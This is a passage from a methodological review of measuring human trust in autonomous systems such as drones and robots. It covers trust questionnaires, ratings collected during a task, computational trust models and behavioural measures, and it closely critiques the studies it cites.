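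*Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024) pooled data from six experiments from the US Army's research laboratory. Participants worked with an autonomous agent to identify targets in a simulated environment and filled in Jian's scale after each trial. After cleaning, the data contained 503 questionnaires from 91 people. The table shows the loading of each item on its own factor.

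| Item, in short | Factor | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | Distrust | 0.84 |
| Underhanded | Distrust | 0.79 |
| Suspicious of it | Distrust | 0.87 |
| Wary of it | Distrust | 0.75 |
| Harmful outcome | Distrust | 0.71 |
| Confident in it | Trust | 0.88 |
| Provides security | Trust | 0.93 |
| Has integrity | Trust | 0.89 |
| Dependable | Trust | 0.89 |
| Reliable | Trust | 0.91 |
| Can trust it | Trust | 0.90 |
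| Familiar with it | Trust | 0.62 |

The familiarity item fits worst, which is unsurprising because a person can be very familiar with a drone that performs badly. Wright and colleagues suggest rewording it or testing the scale without it.

Because some people had filled in the scale many times, the researchers repeated the analysis using only each person's first questionnaire, and again found two factors. With the distrust items reverse-scored, the factors correlated at 0.56 in the full data and 0.69 in the first questionnaires. The researchers had also removed questionnaires with the same answer to every item, and those with nearly the same answers to the trust and distrust items. This excluded careless participants, who can create a false second factor, but probably also some people with mixed feelings.

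Wright and colleagues say that a goodness-of-fit test supported the two-factor model, but they seem to have misinterpreted the result. In this test a small p-value counts against the model, and the p-values were below 0.001 for the full data and 0.010 for the first questionnaires. The eigenvalues are better evidence for two factors. In the full data they were 7.20 and 1.98 for the first two factors and 0.56 for the third.

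The researchers then rescored an experiment in which 20 people worked with an agent that explained itself in different ways. With the combined score, trust was significantly lower when participants had to fill in the agent's missing reasoning than when the agent inferred it from their input. With separate scores, trust fell from 5.16 to 4.50 and distrust rose from 2.14 to 2.55. Neither change was significant, although the fall in trust came close. Wright and colleagues present these opposite movements as a benefit of separate scores, but trust and distrust would also move in opposite directions if they were two ends of a single dimension.

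Trust scores correlated with the agent's perceived reliability in all four conditions, but distrust scores did so in only one. This is a better argument for separating the two scores, though with 20 people, chance could easily produce such a pattern.

### Validation for AI, and a three-item version

McGrath and colleagues tested Jian's scale in two studies of 270 people each. Participants read a short description of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or another AI application. One study varied the system's performance and the other its integrity. Trust was higher for the better system in every comparison, by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations.

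These studies also found two factors, but McGrath and colleagues still averaged all 12 items, partly because alpha was 0.94. A high alpha does not justify averaging them, as the example of two unrelated groups of items shows. Scharowski and colleagues strongly advise against a combined score. Reporting two averages is safer because readers cannot recover them from a combined score, and can still combine them if the second factor turns out to be an artefact.

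McGrath and colleagues then made a short form for experiments that need frequent measurements. It keeps three of the 12 items, those on confidence, reliability and being able to trust the system. In two further studies of about 180 people each, the short form distinguished better systems from worse ones and predicted people's intentions about as well as the full scale did. It also detected differences in integrity, although none of its items mentions integrity.

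The short form's alpha of 0.97 implies an average correlation of about 0.92 between its three items, so using it is close to asking one question three times. That matters little if the aim is to track overall trust. But the short form omits distrust, and nobody in these studies used the system they rated, so an experimenter should pilot the form with the actual machine.

### Five alternatives

The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) has nine items, four about understanding the system and five about its performance. Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, explain that defence researchers could previously judge trust only by watching whether people relied on a system. Items that attribute intentions to machines had annoyed operators, so the developers avoided them. The scale showed the same two factors in military-affiliated and civilian samples, and its scores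 predicted related attitudes. It suits a drone or a decision aid, but cannot show whether people think a machine is honest or fair.

Körber's scale covers competence, predictability, the developers' intentions, familiarity, propensity to trust and overall trust. It is similar to Lee and See's division of trust into performance, process and purpose. Razin and Feigh rate the scale's validation as good, but note that the items on predictability and the developers' intentions merged into one factor. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) gives the scale a score of 62%, and its reviewers doubt that the final items capture Körber's definition of trust as willingness to be vulnerable. An experimenter who has adopted Mayer's definition, which also rests on this willingness, should therefore add a question that asks about it directly.

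In Schaefer's questionnaire, people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will, for example, function successfully or make errors. The experimenter can compare some of these estimates with what the robot did, which is hard to do with a rating of 5 out of 7. Schaefer tested 630 people in six rounds, but only the last 102 helped validate the final scale. Razin and Feigh also criticise the factor analysis, in which no item had a loading above 0.7. The 14-item version is useful for its percentages, but little evidence supports dividing it into separate factors.

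Stephanie Merritt's six-item scale measures trust in a particular machine's competence and dependability, with alphas from 0.87 to 0.92. Merritt developed separate scales for liking the machine and for propensity to trust, so an experimenter can check whether people trust a drone or merely like it. Razin and Feigh call the trust scale a reasonable choice for a single overall score, but want more testing of its reliability and validity.

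Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle's Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) is the only one of these scales with a substantial set of moral items. Its original version has 16 items in four groups: reliable, capable, ethical and sincere. Participants can mark an item as not applicable to the machine. This is fairer than making them rate a drone's sincerity, but it complicates the analysis. If people who regard the drone as a tool skip the moral items, the moral average comes only from people willing to judge it morally. The experimenter should report how many people answered these items in each condition.

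### What 62 questionnaires have in common

Razin and Feigh found 62 different questionnaires in the 173 experiments they reviewed, and a third of the experiments used home-made ones. About a quarter of the 62 had no published analysis of reliability or validity, and another quarter had only a Cronbach's alpha. Questionnaires that divided trust into several factors were better tested than those that treated it as one.

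Beneath the different names, Razin and Feigh identified ten recurring factors. They then combined the results of 15 studies that had estimated how such factors relate to one another. In the resulting model, general faith in technology comes first. It affects how people see a new situation, including how familiar and normal it seems and what emotions the machine evokes. These impressions shape the "shared mental model", a person's sense of how well they and the machine understand each other. That model supports three kinds of trust:

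- capability-based trust, that the machine can do the job
- affective trust, that it will support the person's goals
- structural trust, that it will follow rules and norms

Capability-based trust (partial correlation 0.47), structural trust (0.40) and affective trust (0.37) all contribute to general trust. Partial correlations hold other factors constant. A questionnaire that covers only competence may therefore miss much of what makes up trust. General trust in turn affects the intention to use the machine, with a stronger partial correlation of 0.63.

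The model is a useful checklist, but there is little evidence for many of its 29 relationships. Fifteen come from a single study, and only nine come from three or more. Seven of those nine vary widely between studies. Some studies also found influence in the reverse causal direction, and correlations between questionnaire answers cannot show which factor causes which. The intention to use a machine is also a questionnaire answer, so the model does not cover behaviour.

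### When the machine varies from run to run

Most trust scales were not designed with machines that behave differently each time in mind. A drone may vary its path but nearly always find the test dummy. Two people with the same opinion of that drone may still answer the same question differently, because one is thinking of the path and the other of the result.

Scores on the MDMT's reliability items, which participants rate from 0 to 7, can depend heavily on whether participants judge the drone by its results or its path. Someone who judges results might rate the drone 6 on "reliable", "predictable", "can count on" and "consistent", for an average of 6. Someone who thinks just as highly of its results but judges "predictable" and "consistent" by the path might rate those two items 1, for an average of 3.5. Other scales contain similar items.

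| Scale | Item, in short | What the participant may be rating |
|---|---|---|
| Jian | Reliable | All flights so far, the last flight, or whether the failures were acceptable |
| TOAST | Performs consistently | The same actions each time, or the same results |
| TOAST | Rarely surprises me | The path, the outcome, or the participant's own experience with drones |
| Körber | Hard to tell what it will do next | The next turn, which may be unpredictable by design |
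| Schaefer | Percentage of the time it functions successfully | Past success rate, or a forecast |
| Merritt | Behaves in consistent ways | Actions or results |

Part of the solution is to specify the task and the period. "Across the flights you have just seen, how reliable was the drone at finding the dummy?" is about the past, while "How reliable will it be on the next flight?" requires a forecast. The experimenter can compare an answer to the first question with the drone's actual success rate on those flights. A participant who saw 16 successes in 20 flights and reports 60% may have missed or forgotten some successes, or may be giving extra weight to the failures.

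*Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed* (Lee, 2025) also found in a pilot that questions about the particular machine and task were easier to interpret. Its instrument measures responsivity, the quality Chiou and Lee emphasise in a machine partner.

Items such as "I understand how the system works" have a different problem, because reported understanding can differ from both the ability to predict the system and trust in it. A participant may understand that a language model picks words partly at random but be unable to predict its next answer because of that randomness. Another may feel that they understand a drone after five flights that were similar only by luck. Understanding can also rightly lower trust, if the participant learns that the machine is unsafe in the dark. Experimenters should score understanding separately from trust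 and test it with a few factual questions, such as what the drone does when it loses its signal.

Variation can also change the structure of a scale. If a drone always flies the same path, answers to "reliable" and "predictable" may correlate so closely that the two items form one factor. If the drone varies its path, they may form two. A difference in average scores between the people who worked with each drone could then reflect both how much they trusted it and how they understood the questions. A scale has measurement invariance if it measures trust in the same way in both groups. Statisticians test for this by checking whether the loadings and the typical answers at a given level of trust are the same in both groups. The test usually needs hundreds of people, but a small laboratory can at least plot each group's average answer to each item. If only the items on consistency differ, the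 difference in overall scores may not reflect a difference in trust.

### Can the scales detect a change in trust?

A scale can have a good factor structure and a high alpha but still fail to detect a change in trust. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) examines whether existing surveys, developed for people or for automation, miss what is distinctive about teams of people and autonomous agents. The concern is reasonable because none of Jian's items, for example, covers whether a drone shares what it knows or adapts when its partner changes plan. The proceedings also contain a corrigendum to the paper, so anyone using its results should check them against the correction.

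*Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* compared Jian's scale, the MDMT and a single question in a COVID-19 triage scenario. All three were equally sensitive to changes in trust. A single question can therefore be useful when experimenters have no time for more, but it may not show whether a drop in trust reflects doubts about the machine's competence or its honesty.

Sensitivity also depends on the size of the change. In McGrath and colleagues' studies of written descriptions, the gaps were at least 1.5 standard deviations, large enough to detect with about ten people per group. Detecting a gap of half a standard deviation takes 64 per group by the usual calculation. Wilson and colleagues may also have found no difference in trust between their two groups of drone operators because the sample was too small, rather than because the questionnaires were poor. Before the main study,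 an experimenter can pilot the scale on two obviously different versions of the machine. If the scores barely differ, the scale is unlikely to detect anything subtler.

### Choosing a scale

The choice should follow from the definition of trust and from what the machine does:

1. Write down whose trust the experiment concerns, in which machine, for which task and over what period.
2. Sort each candidate scale's items by what they measure. Akyurt (2026), in *Trust Measurement in Human-Technology Interaction*, did this for 263 items from 63 recent studies, using the categories performance, benevolence, integrity and overall trust. Reject a scale if most of its items fall outside the chosen definition.
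3. Check whether anyone has validated the scale with similar people and machines, and how many factors they found.
4. Show the machine to five or ten people, let them see it vary, and ask what they had in mind when they answered each item.
5. Decide before collecting data which items go into which score, and when participants will answer. Razin and Feigh warn that questions about trust can themselves arouse suspicion, which is a reason not to ask about deception just before the task.
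6. Afterwards, report omega for each score and test the factor structure if the sample is large enough. If it is too small, publish the answers to each item so that others can pool them.

Merritt's six items are a sensible default for measuring overall attitude towards one machine, though Jian's twelve are better when comparison with earlier work matters. TOAST suits experiments on what operators understand, and the MDMT suits machines that make choices with moral consequences. Schaefer's percentages are useful for comparing beliefs with a log. Razin and Feigh consider Harrison McKnight's questionnaire on trust in a specific technology the most complete and best validated of the twelve questionnaires they examined closely, but with 39 items it is practical only before or after a task.

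A common mistake is to write a single new question and treat it as a trust scale. A single rating is useful when the experimenter must interrupt a task repeatedly, but internal consistency cannot be estimated from one question, and a new question has no earlier results for comparison. An item from a validated scale is a better choice than a new question.

Changing the wording of a validated scale is also risky. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications do this, for example by replacing "system" with "artificial intelligence". This can affect the scores because people judge a technology differently depending on what it is called. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which covers Jian's scale, warns that changing the components of a validated measure can easily undermine it. But keeping "the system" can be worse if participants don't know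 whether it means the drone, its display or the whole team. The experimenter should name the machine, use the same name in every condition, leave the rest of the item unchanged and publish the exact wording.

Finally, researchers often average items that belong to different factors. Suppose one operator rates a drone 7 on each of TOAST's four understanding items and 3 on each of its five performance items. Another rates it 3 on each understanding item and an average of 6.2 on the performance items. Both average 4.8 overall, although the first operator understands the drone well and thinks it performs poorly, while the second understands it less well and thinks it performs very well.

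## Following trust as it changes during a task

An operator's trust in an unpredictable drone can rise over several good searches, fall after a failure and recover before the mission ends. A questionnaire at the end records only the final level of trust. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, call this the "snapshot" view of trust, and point out that two people can give the same rating even if their trust changed in quite different ways along the way.

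*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) shows that comparing only the first and last trust ratings can miss large changes in between. Thirty people worked with a robot that first succeeded and then failed at each of two tasks, and they rated their trust from 0 to 100 at nine points. Average trust fell from 76.5 to 57.0 after the first failure, then rose to 65.6 when the robot apologised with a sad face. It rose to 74.2 when the robot succeeded at the second task and fell to 54.1 when it failed again. After another apology, trust rose to 61.0, just below the average rating people had given before they worked with the robot.

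With a non-deterministic machine, the last rating depends partly on how recently the machine happened to fail. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) argues that trust changes both suddenly, after events such as a violation, and continuously, for example as people's awareness of the situation changes. Ratings taken only around failures would miss the continuous changes.

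### Ways to ask during the task

The most direct method is to pause the task and ask for a rating, as Trujillo did at 10, 20 and 30 seconds. This gives an absolute level of trust at a known moment, but the number of ratings grows quickly. *Measuring Trust in a Simulated Human Agent Team Task* (Ficke, Addis and colleagues, 2023) describes an hour-long search in which a pop-up every ten minutes asks participants to rate two drones, two ground vehicles and the team as a whole, for a total of 30 ratings. In the data that Guo and Yang analysed, participants answered three questions after each of 100 trials. Pauses also give people a rest, which can relieve the time pressure the experimenter wanted to study.

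A less demanding method is to ask only whether trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) used it with 51 people who supervised a simulated swarm searching for 30 survivors while also doing subtractions. A 14-item questionnaire set each person's starting score. After that, each reported rise or fall moved the score by five points out of 100, and the simulation paused only if 45 seconds had passed without a report.

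Participants don't have to choose a number, but each report they forget shifts every later value by five points. A single report also lowers the score by the same amount for a serious failure as for a slight disappointment, so recording a fall of 20 points, about the size of those in the robot experiment, takes four separate reports.

Continuous input avoids pauses. The participant moves a slider or dial whenever their trust changes, and the software records its position throughout. This can time a change to within a few seconds, but the participant needs a free hand and has to give the slider some attention. A flat line is also ambiguous, because the participant may have kept the same level of trust or forgotten the slider. Recording the position ten times a second produces 7,200 values in a 12-minute mission, but if the participant moved the slider twice, those values include only two new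 reports of trust.

| Method | Interruption | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for a 0–100 rating | High, because the task stops | Misses whatever happens between pauses |
| Report a rise, a fall or no change | Low, apart from reminders | Errors accumulate, and large changes need several reports |
| Continuous slider or dial | No pauses, but a constant demand on attention | Cannot distinguish steady trust from a neglected slider |

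### How asking can change the answer

Repeatedly asking participants how much they trust a machine may change that trust. The questions remind them that the machine might fail, so they may check it more often. Some people will repeat their last answer to seem consistent. Others may take a question as a hint that something has gone wrong, especially if the experimenter asks only after failures. Asking on a fixed schedule, after successes as well as failures, avoids giving that hint.

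An experimenter can estimate how repeated questions about trust affect participants by randomly assigning some of them to watch the same recorded runs but answer only at the end. If this group's final ratings, or the number of times they checked the machine, differ from those of participants who answered throughout, the repeated questions probably influenced trust or behaviour. A small laboratory will detect only a large effect this way.

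### Level, drop and recovery

Researchers can compare people by reducing each person's series of trust ratings to a few numbers. For example, two operators might rate their trust in a drone every two minutes during a task in which the drone fails once, at minute 5.

| Minute | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 60 | 70 | 80 | 50 | 56 | 62 | 68 | 70 |
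| Operator B | 60 | 62 | 66 | 60 | 64 | 66 | 68 | 70 |

The **average level** is the area under the curve divided by the duration. To find the area, the researcher multiplies the average of each pair of consecutive ratings by the time between them, then adds the results. Operator A's first interval contributes (60 + 70)/2 × 2 = 130, and all seven intervals total 902. Dividing by 14 minutes gives 64.4, which is also Operator B's average.

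**Drop** is the last rating before the failure minus the first one after it. A's drop is 80 − 50 = 30 points, and B's is 66 − 60 = 6.

**Speed of recovery** can be measured as the time trust takes to regain half the loss, counted from the first rating after the failure. A has to return to 65. A straight line between the ratings at minutes 10 and 12 reaches 65 at minute 11, so A's half-recovery takes 5 minutes. B has to return to 63, which takes 1.5 minutes.

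The two operators have the same first rating, last rating and average, and differ only in A's drop and recovery. If A had given ratings only at minutes 0 and 10, they would have been 60 and 62, and the researcher would have missed the 30-point fall. Even the rating at minute 6 may understate the fall, since A could already have begun to recover. An experimenter who schedules a failure should therefore collect one rating just before it and another just after.

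If people report their trust whenever they like, someone who reports often after failures will have many low ratings, which pull down a simple mean. The area under the curve corrects for this because it accounts for the time between ratings. Recovery percentages are unreliable when the drop is small, since a person who loses two points and regains four has a calculated recovery of 200%. Trust also fluctuates without any failure, so it helps to compare each drop with the change over the same minutes among people whose drone succeeded.

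Some researchers summarise the whole curve as a trend. Zanjanpour, Kokate and colleagues, in *Quantifying Trust in Human-Robot Interaction for Advanced Air Mobility Systems*, had 40 people steer a simulated drone past obstacles 30 times, switching between automatic and manual control. They divided the length of each flown path by the length of the optimal path, and took a falling ratio as a sign of growing trust. The correlation between the ratio and run number was −0.23, so run number accounted for about 5% of the variation in the ratio. Practice at placing waypoints would produce the same trend. The researchers also left out the runs in which people kept the drone on automatic throughout, which arguably showed the most trust.

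### A running score in two simulators

The Continuous Online Numerical Score (CONS) is a rating from 1 (no trust) to 5 (total trust) that participants can update at any time. *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) introduced it in a simulated search for tornado survivors in Houston. Twenty-eight people flew four 12-minute missions with four or eight drones while the system suggested flight paths. The suggestions switched between good and poor every three minutes. One key raised the score by a point, another lowered it and a third confirmed it. A prompt flashed 30 seconds after the last report, so each mission could have up to 24 prompts.

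Hartzler and colleagues compared the latest trust score with what people did next. They counted accepting a suggestion unread as high trust, reading it first as moderately low trust, and rejecting it unread as very low trust. Scores and behaviour were significantly related, and people accepted suggestions unread more often when their scores were high. Although there were 841 sets of suggestions, the evidence is limited because people read 81% of them first and accepted only 23 unread. The significance test also treats the responses as independent, although they came from 28 people.

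Scores were higher when the suggestions were good. In the first three minutes, they averaged 2.98 with good suggestions and 2.66 with poor ones, a small difference on a scale that only allows whole points. Scores did not correlate meaningfully with mission performance. Participants often ignored the prompts until a researcher told them to respond, and Hartzler and colleagues concede that these reminders may have added to the workload. Ignored prompts also weaken the comparison between scores and behaviour, which depends on the last score still being accurate.

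In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) moved CONS to a tablet in an F-16 simulator. Fourteen military pilots and 14 novices directed four autonomous aircraft against enemy air defences. The tablet showed the system's confidence that each of five radar tracks was a real target rather than a decoy, and participants learned which it was after acting on each track. The CONS display blinked if a participant had not used it for 45 seconds.

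Scielzo and Lin gave more weight to trust ratings that came soon after participants learned the truth. They call the result "time-weighted", but unlike the area under the curve, it measures how participants reacted to that information more than their average trust over a mission. The weighted score averaged 3.82 in the two missions with mostly accurate recommendations and 2.37 in the other two. It correlated at 0.59 with a version of Schaefer's questionnaire that participants filled in after each mission, which is reasonable evidence that the two measure something similar.

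The running score, however, had no significant correlation with performance, while the questionnaire correlated at 0.41 with how accurately people identified the tracks and at 0.48 with how often they followed recommendations. One possible reason is that people who fill in a questionnaire after a mission already know how it went.

Scielzo and Lin also conclude that accuracy at the start of a mission anchors trust, so that later changes make little difference, but this needs more support. Their text says that mission 3 began with three accurate recommendations and mission 4 began with none, while their table of conditions gives mission 3 none at the start and mission 4 two. The trust scores fit the text better. Even so, the mission that began well had three accurate recommendations out of five and the one that began badly had two, so either early accuracy or overall accuracy could explain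 the difference in trust. The comparison also uses one score per mission, which cannot show whether trust changed during the mission. Plotting the ratings for each recommendation in order would test the conclusion more directly.

### Regression on past ratings and performance

Mathematical models can estimate trust between ratings, so researchers can ask participants to rate their trust less often. In *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 papers with such models, some of which concern a robot's trust in others. They describe two broad approaches, deterministic and probabilistic.

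The oldest approach predicts the next rating from the last one and from what the machine has just done. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, give the equation that John Lee and Neville Moray fitted to ratings from operators of a simulated juice pasteurisation plant:

T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁[P(t) + φ₂P(t−1)] + A₂[F(t) + φ₃F(t−1)] + a(t)

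T(t) is trust after trial t, P is the plant's performance, F records whether a fault occurred, and a(t) is random noise. The other symbols are constants that the researcher estimates. The first, φ₁, describes how long a change in trust lasts. If it is 0.8 and nothing else changes, about half of a fall in trust remains three trials later. Trujillo's drone-arrival equation is similar but simpler, because it uses past ratings but not the drone's actual performance.

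Ji Gao and John Lee added the operator's self-confidence. In their model, trust moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the operator's current belief about what the automation can do. With a fraction of 0.2, if trust is 80 and the belief drops to 40, trust falls only to 72. Self-confidence follows the same rule. The preference for automation is trust minus self-confidence, so the model can explain why an operator with falling trust still leaves the automation on.

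Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that Lee and Moray's equation adds up the influences on trust without explanation, and that it depends on the definitions of performance and faults used in one experiment. Like Trujillo's equation, it can also predict trust above the top of the scale.

Trust may also fall faster than it rises, which an equation with a single performance term cannot represent. Williams and colleagues therefore used one equation when the swarm was doing better than a benchmark based on its own record, and another when it was doing worse. They fitted the equations to each person's first session and tested them on the second. They then sorted people into groups they called ambivalent (59%), pessimistic (33%) and optimistic (8%, or about four people).

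The largest prediction error within each group was smaller than the largest error from one model for everybody. But the largest error among four people will usually be smaller than the largest error among 51, whatever the model. The group labels may also be misleading. In the pessimistic group's equations, better performance lowers predicted trust, which is hard to interpret as a reaction to the swarm.

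### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang treat trust as a running count of evidence. Their model describes an operator's trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a Beta distribution, a probability curve whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The predicted trust is the average of that distribution:

trust = α/(α + β)

Each success adds a weight to α, and each failure adds a weight to β. Suppose an operator starts with α = 4 and β = 1, and the weights are 1 for a success and 2 for a failure.

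| Event | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 1 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Success | 5 | 1 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Failure | 5 | 3 | 5/8 = 0.63 |

It would take ten more successes in a row to bring trust back to 0.83. A failure lowers trust less as the operator gains experience. An operator with α = 40 and β = 10 also has a trust of 0.80, but a failure lowers it only to 0.77. This fits a finding cited by Tabatabaei and colleagues that trust tends to fall most after the first failure. If the machine has constant reliability r, trust eventually settles at r × (success weight) / [r × (success weight) + (1 − r) × (failure weight)]. With these weights, trust in a drone that succeeds 80% of the time settles at 0.67.

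Guo and Yang personalise the model by estimating four numbers for each person: the starting α and β and the two weights. They use data from earlier participants to find plausible values, then narrow these down with the new person's own ratings. They tested this on 39 people who each did 100 trials with four simulated drones that detected threats. They predicted each person's trust in turn, using data from the other 38 people, the person's own first ten ratings and then one rating every ten trials.

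The model's typical error was 0.072, or about seven points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's regression. The error rose only a little when ratings were less frequent, from 0.059 with a rating every two trials to 0.085 with one every 25. An experimenter could therefore ask every tenth trial instead of every second, dropping four questions out of five, with about one extra point of error. However, Guo and Yang did not compare the model with simply carrying the last rating forward, which might do nearly as well once trust has settled.

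### Trust as a hidden state

Hidden-state models estimate trust from evidence that includes the operator's actions. Suppose an operator overrides a drone 10% of the time when in a high-trust state and 50% of the time when in a low-trust state. The model starts with an 80% probability of high trust. If the operator overrides the drone, that probability falls to (0.8 × 0.1)/(0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 44%. A full model also includes the chance that the operator moves between states after a success or failure.

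The best-known hidden-state model of trust is OPTIMo, by Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek, which estimates trust from the machine's performance and the operator's behaviour, such as interventions. In Guo and Yang's comparison it had the largest error of the three models, 0.139, but they had removed the behavioural information so that all the models used the same data. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well OPTIMo works as designed. Hidden-state models suit tasks in which operators act often and can rarely answer questions, provided that the researcher can separate low trust from other reasons for an override.

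### Where the models fail

Guo and Yang's model predicts well when the machine's ability is constant, each attempt clearly succeeds or fails, and the operator learns the result immediately. They list these conditions as limitations, and a drone that learns would violate the first. If an operator with α = 40 and β = 10 sees the drone break down and fail five times in a row, a model with a failure weight of 2 still predicts a trust of 0.67, although many people would have stopped using the drone by then.

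The model also does not account for the order of successes and failures. After nine successes and one failure, its trust estimate for the operator in the worked example is 0.81, whether the failure came first or last. An operator who has just watched the drone crash would probably report less trust. This is a serious weakness for experiments on uneven performance, where a model that gradually discounts old evidence would be a better choice.

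Some people do not fit the model. Guo and Yang sorted their participants into "Bayesian decision makers", who follow the model, "oscillators", whose ratings swing widely, and "disbelievers", whose trust stays low. They used prediction error as one of the two sorting features, so membership in the first two groups partly reflects how well the model fitted. Four participants reported very low trust almost throughout, which the drones' successes would not explain.

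Trust can also change for reasons other than success and failure. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026), a pilot study of spoken collaboration with a robot, found that trust seemed to follow the quality and tone of the interaction more than task success. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe professional dancers who gradually came to trust an unpredictable robot as they learned to anticipate its patterns. A model that only counts successes would miss both effects. Vinanzi and colleagues want models to include reciprocity, repair and social signals, although each addition gives researchers more to measure and more to estimate from the same few ratings.

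### Matching the measure to the pace of change

Ficke, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams*, suggest choosing measures by how much people interact with the machine and how fast their trust is likely to change. They rated six kinds of measure on eight criteria: sensitivity, ability to explain a change, ability to separate trust from other things, unobtrusiveness, frequency of data, reliability, price and effort. No measure did well on all eight, so they recommend combining measures.

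| Situation | Expected change in trust | Recommended measures |
|---|---|---|
| Written or filmed scenario with little interaction | Almost none | Validated questionnaire; stated or actual use of the machine |
| Short simulation | Moderate | The same, plus single ratings and behaviour specific to the task |
| Long, highly interactive simulation | Rapid | Single ratings, use of the machine, task-specific behaviour, and heart and skin signals |

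The general advice is sensible, but the ratings behind it are informal and sometimes contradictory. Single questions lose marks in the table for frequency of data, yet the text recommends them because researchers can ask them often. They also lose marks for sensitivity, although in the comparison using a COVID-19 triage scenario, one question was as sensitive as two full questionnaires.

The 2023 search experiment also departs from the framework it applies. The framework leaves out validated questionnaires in the third situation, which includes this experiment, but participants still fill in an eight-item one before, halfway through and after the mission. This is a good decision because the pop-ups can show when trust fell and the questionnaire can help explain why. The pop-ups are less well timed for the failures, which occur at about 10, 30 or 50 minutes. If a pop-up appears just before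 a failure, the next one comes almost ten minutes later, when participants may have regained much of their lost trust.

The framework also requires researchers to know how fast trust will change before they have measured it. They can estimate this by running a pilot in which a few people rate the machine after every event, then calculating how long those people take to regain half of the trust they lost. The interval between questions in the main study should be well below that time. Operator A took five minutes, so a rating every two minutes is frequent enough.

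## Inferring trust from behaviour and bodily signals

Asking people about their trust interrupts the task, and their answers depend on how well they know their own attitudes. Researchers can instead record what people do with a machine, or how their bodies react to it, while the task continues.

### Scoring what people do

The simplest score is the share of the machine's recommendations that a person follows. Jones and colleagues used it in experiments with AI assistants, and *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) describes a similar "reliance rate", the share of a user's decisions that agree with the system. This rate can overstate the machine's influence, because people often would have given the same answer without its advice. Kohn and colleagues explain that some researchers therefore ask for the person's answer first,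 then measure how often the person switches when the machine disagrees. Suppose an operator and a drone separately classify 20 photographs and give the same answer for 12. If the operator switches to the drone's answer for four of the other eight, the agreement rate is 16/20, or 80%, but the switching rate is 4/8, or 50%.

In *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022) measured reliance by counting interventions in a crime-mapping game. In each round, an agent placed 12 pins on a map of Denver to show where crime-prevention resources should go, and either of its two human teammates could move them. Each person's reliance score was 12 minus the number of the agent's pins they moved. This score can overstate reliance, because if one teammate quickly moves a bad pin, the other appears to have relied on it.

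Delegating means handing over a task that one could have done oneself. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (Miller, 2022) describes two designs for measuring it. In the first, participants get to know two agents of different quality, then choose one for each new task without seeing its answer. In the second, they get to know a single agent, then choose between it and doing the task themselves. Hussein and colleagues used a version of the second design with a simulated drone swarm and, according to Eloy and colleagues, found that people relied on the swarm more when their trust came from its reliability than from its explanations. In the first design, participants' confidence in their own skill cannot affect the choice, but someone who distrusts both agents still has to pick one.

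Response times are harder to interpret. A quick decision to accept advice suggests trust, because the person saw no need to think it over. But a slow reaction to an alarm can also suggest trust, because someone who was relying on the machine was not ready to step in. Kohn and colleagues call the evidence on reactions to alarms mixed. Eloy and colleagues found that people took about 14 seconds longer to move one of the agent's pins when the agent was less reliable, and interpreted the delay as a sign of mental effort.

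Economists measure trust with the trust game, in which a participant receives a sum of money and may send some of it to a partner, knowing that the amount sent may triple. The score is the share sent, so someone who sends $6 out of $10 scores 60%. In experiments on automation, people usually play after working with the machine, so the score reflects trust built over the whole session. It also reflects their willingness to take risks, which the experimenter can estimate by offering the same bet on a random draw.

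The "trust fall" is named after an exercise in which a person falls backwards and relies on colleagues to catch them. In the machine version that Miller describes, participants first learn what the machine can do, then choose whether to rely on it or solve a problem themselves. In a driving simulator, for example, another car might suddenly cut in while the automatic system is in control. Leaving the controls alone shows trust, but braking may be a reflex rather than a sign of distrust. The test also produces only one yes-or-no answer per person. With 30 people and an even split, the margin of error is about ±18 percentage points.

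| Behaviour | Usual score | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Following advice | Share of recommendations followed, or of disagreements in which the person switches | The person had no time to think |
| Delegating | Share of tasks handed over | Low confidence in one's own skill |
| Intervening | Number of takeovers or corrections | Boredom, or enjoyment of being in control |
| Checking | Number or length of checks | Good practice, or spare time |
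| Decision time | Seconds between advice and decision | A difficult case |
| Staking money | Share of the sum sent | A taste for gambling |
| Trust fall | Whether the person takes over | Reflex |

Kohn and colleagues warn that converting counts into rates can introduce errors. Accepting advice four times out of five and accepting it 40 times out of 50 both give a rate of 80%, but the second is much stronger evidence. A mixed-effects logistic regression preserves this difference because it analyses each choice separately.

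### Counting photographs as distrust

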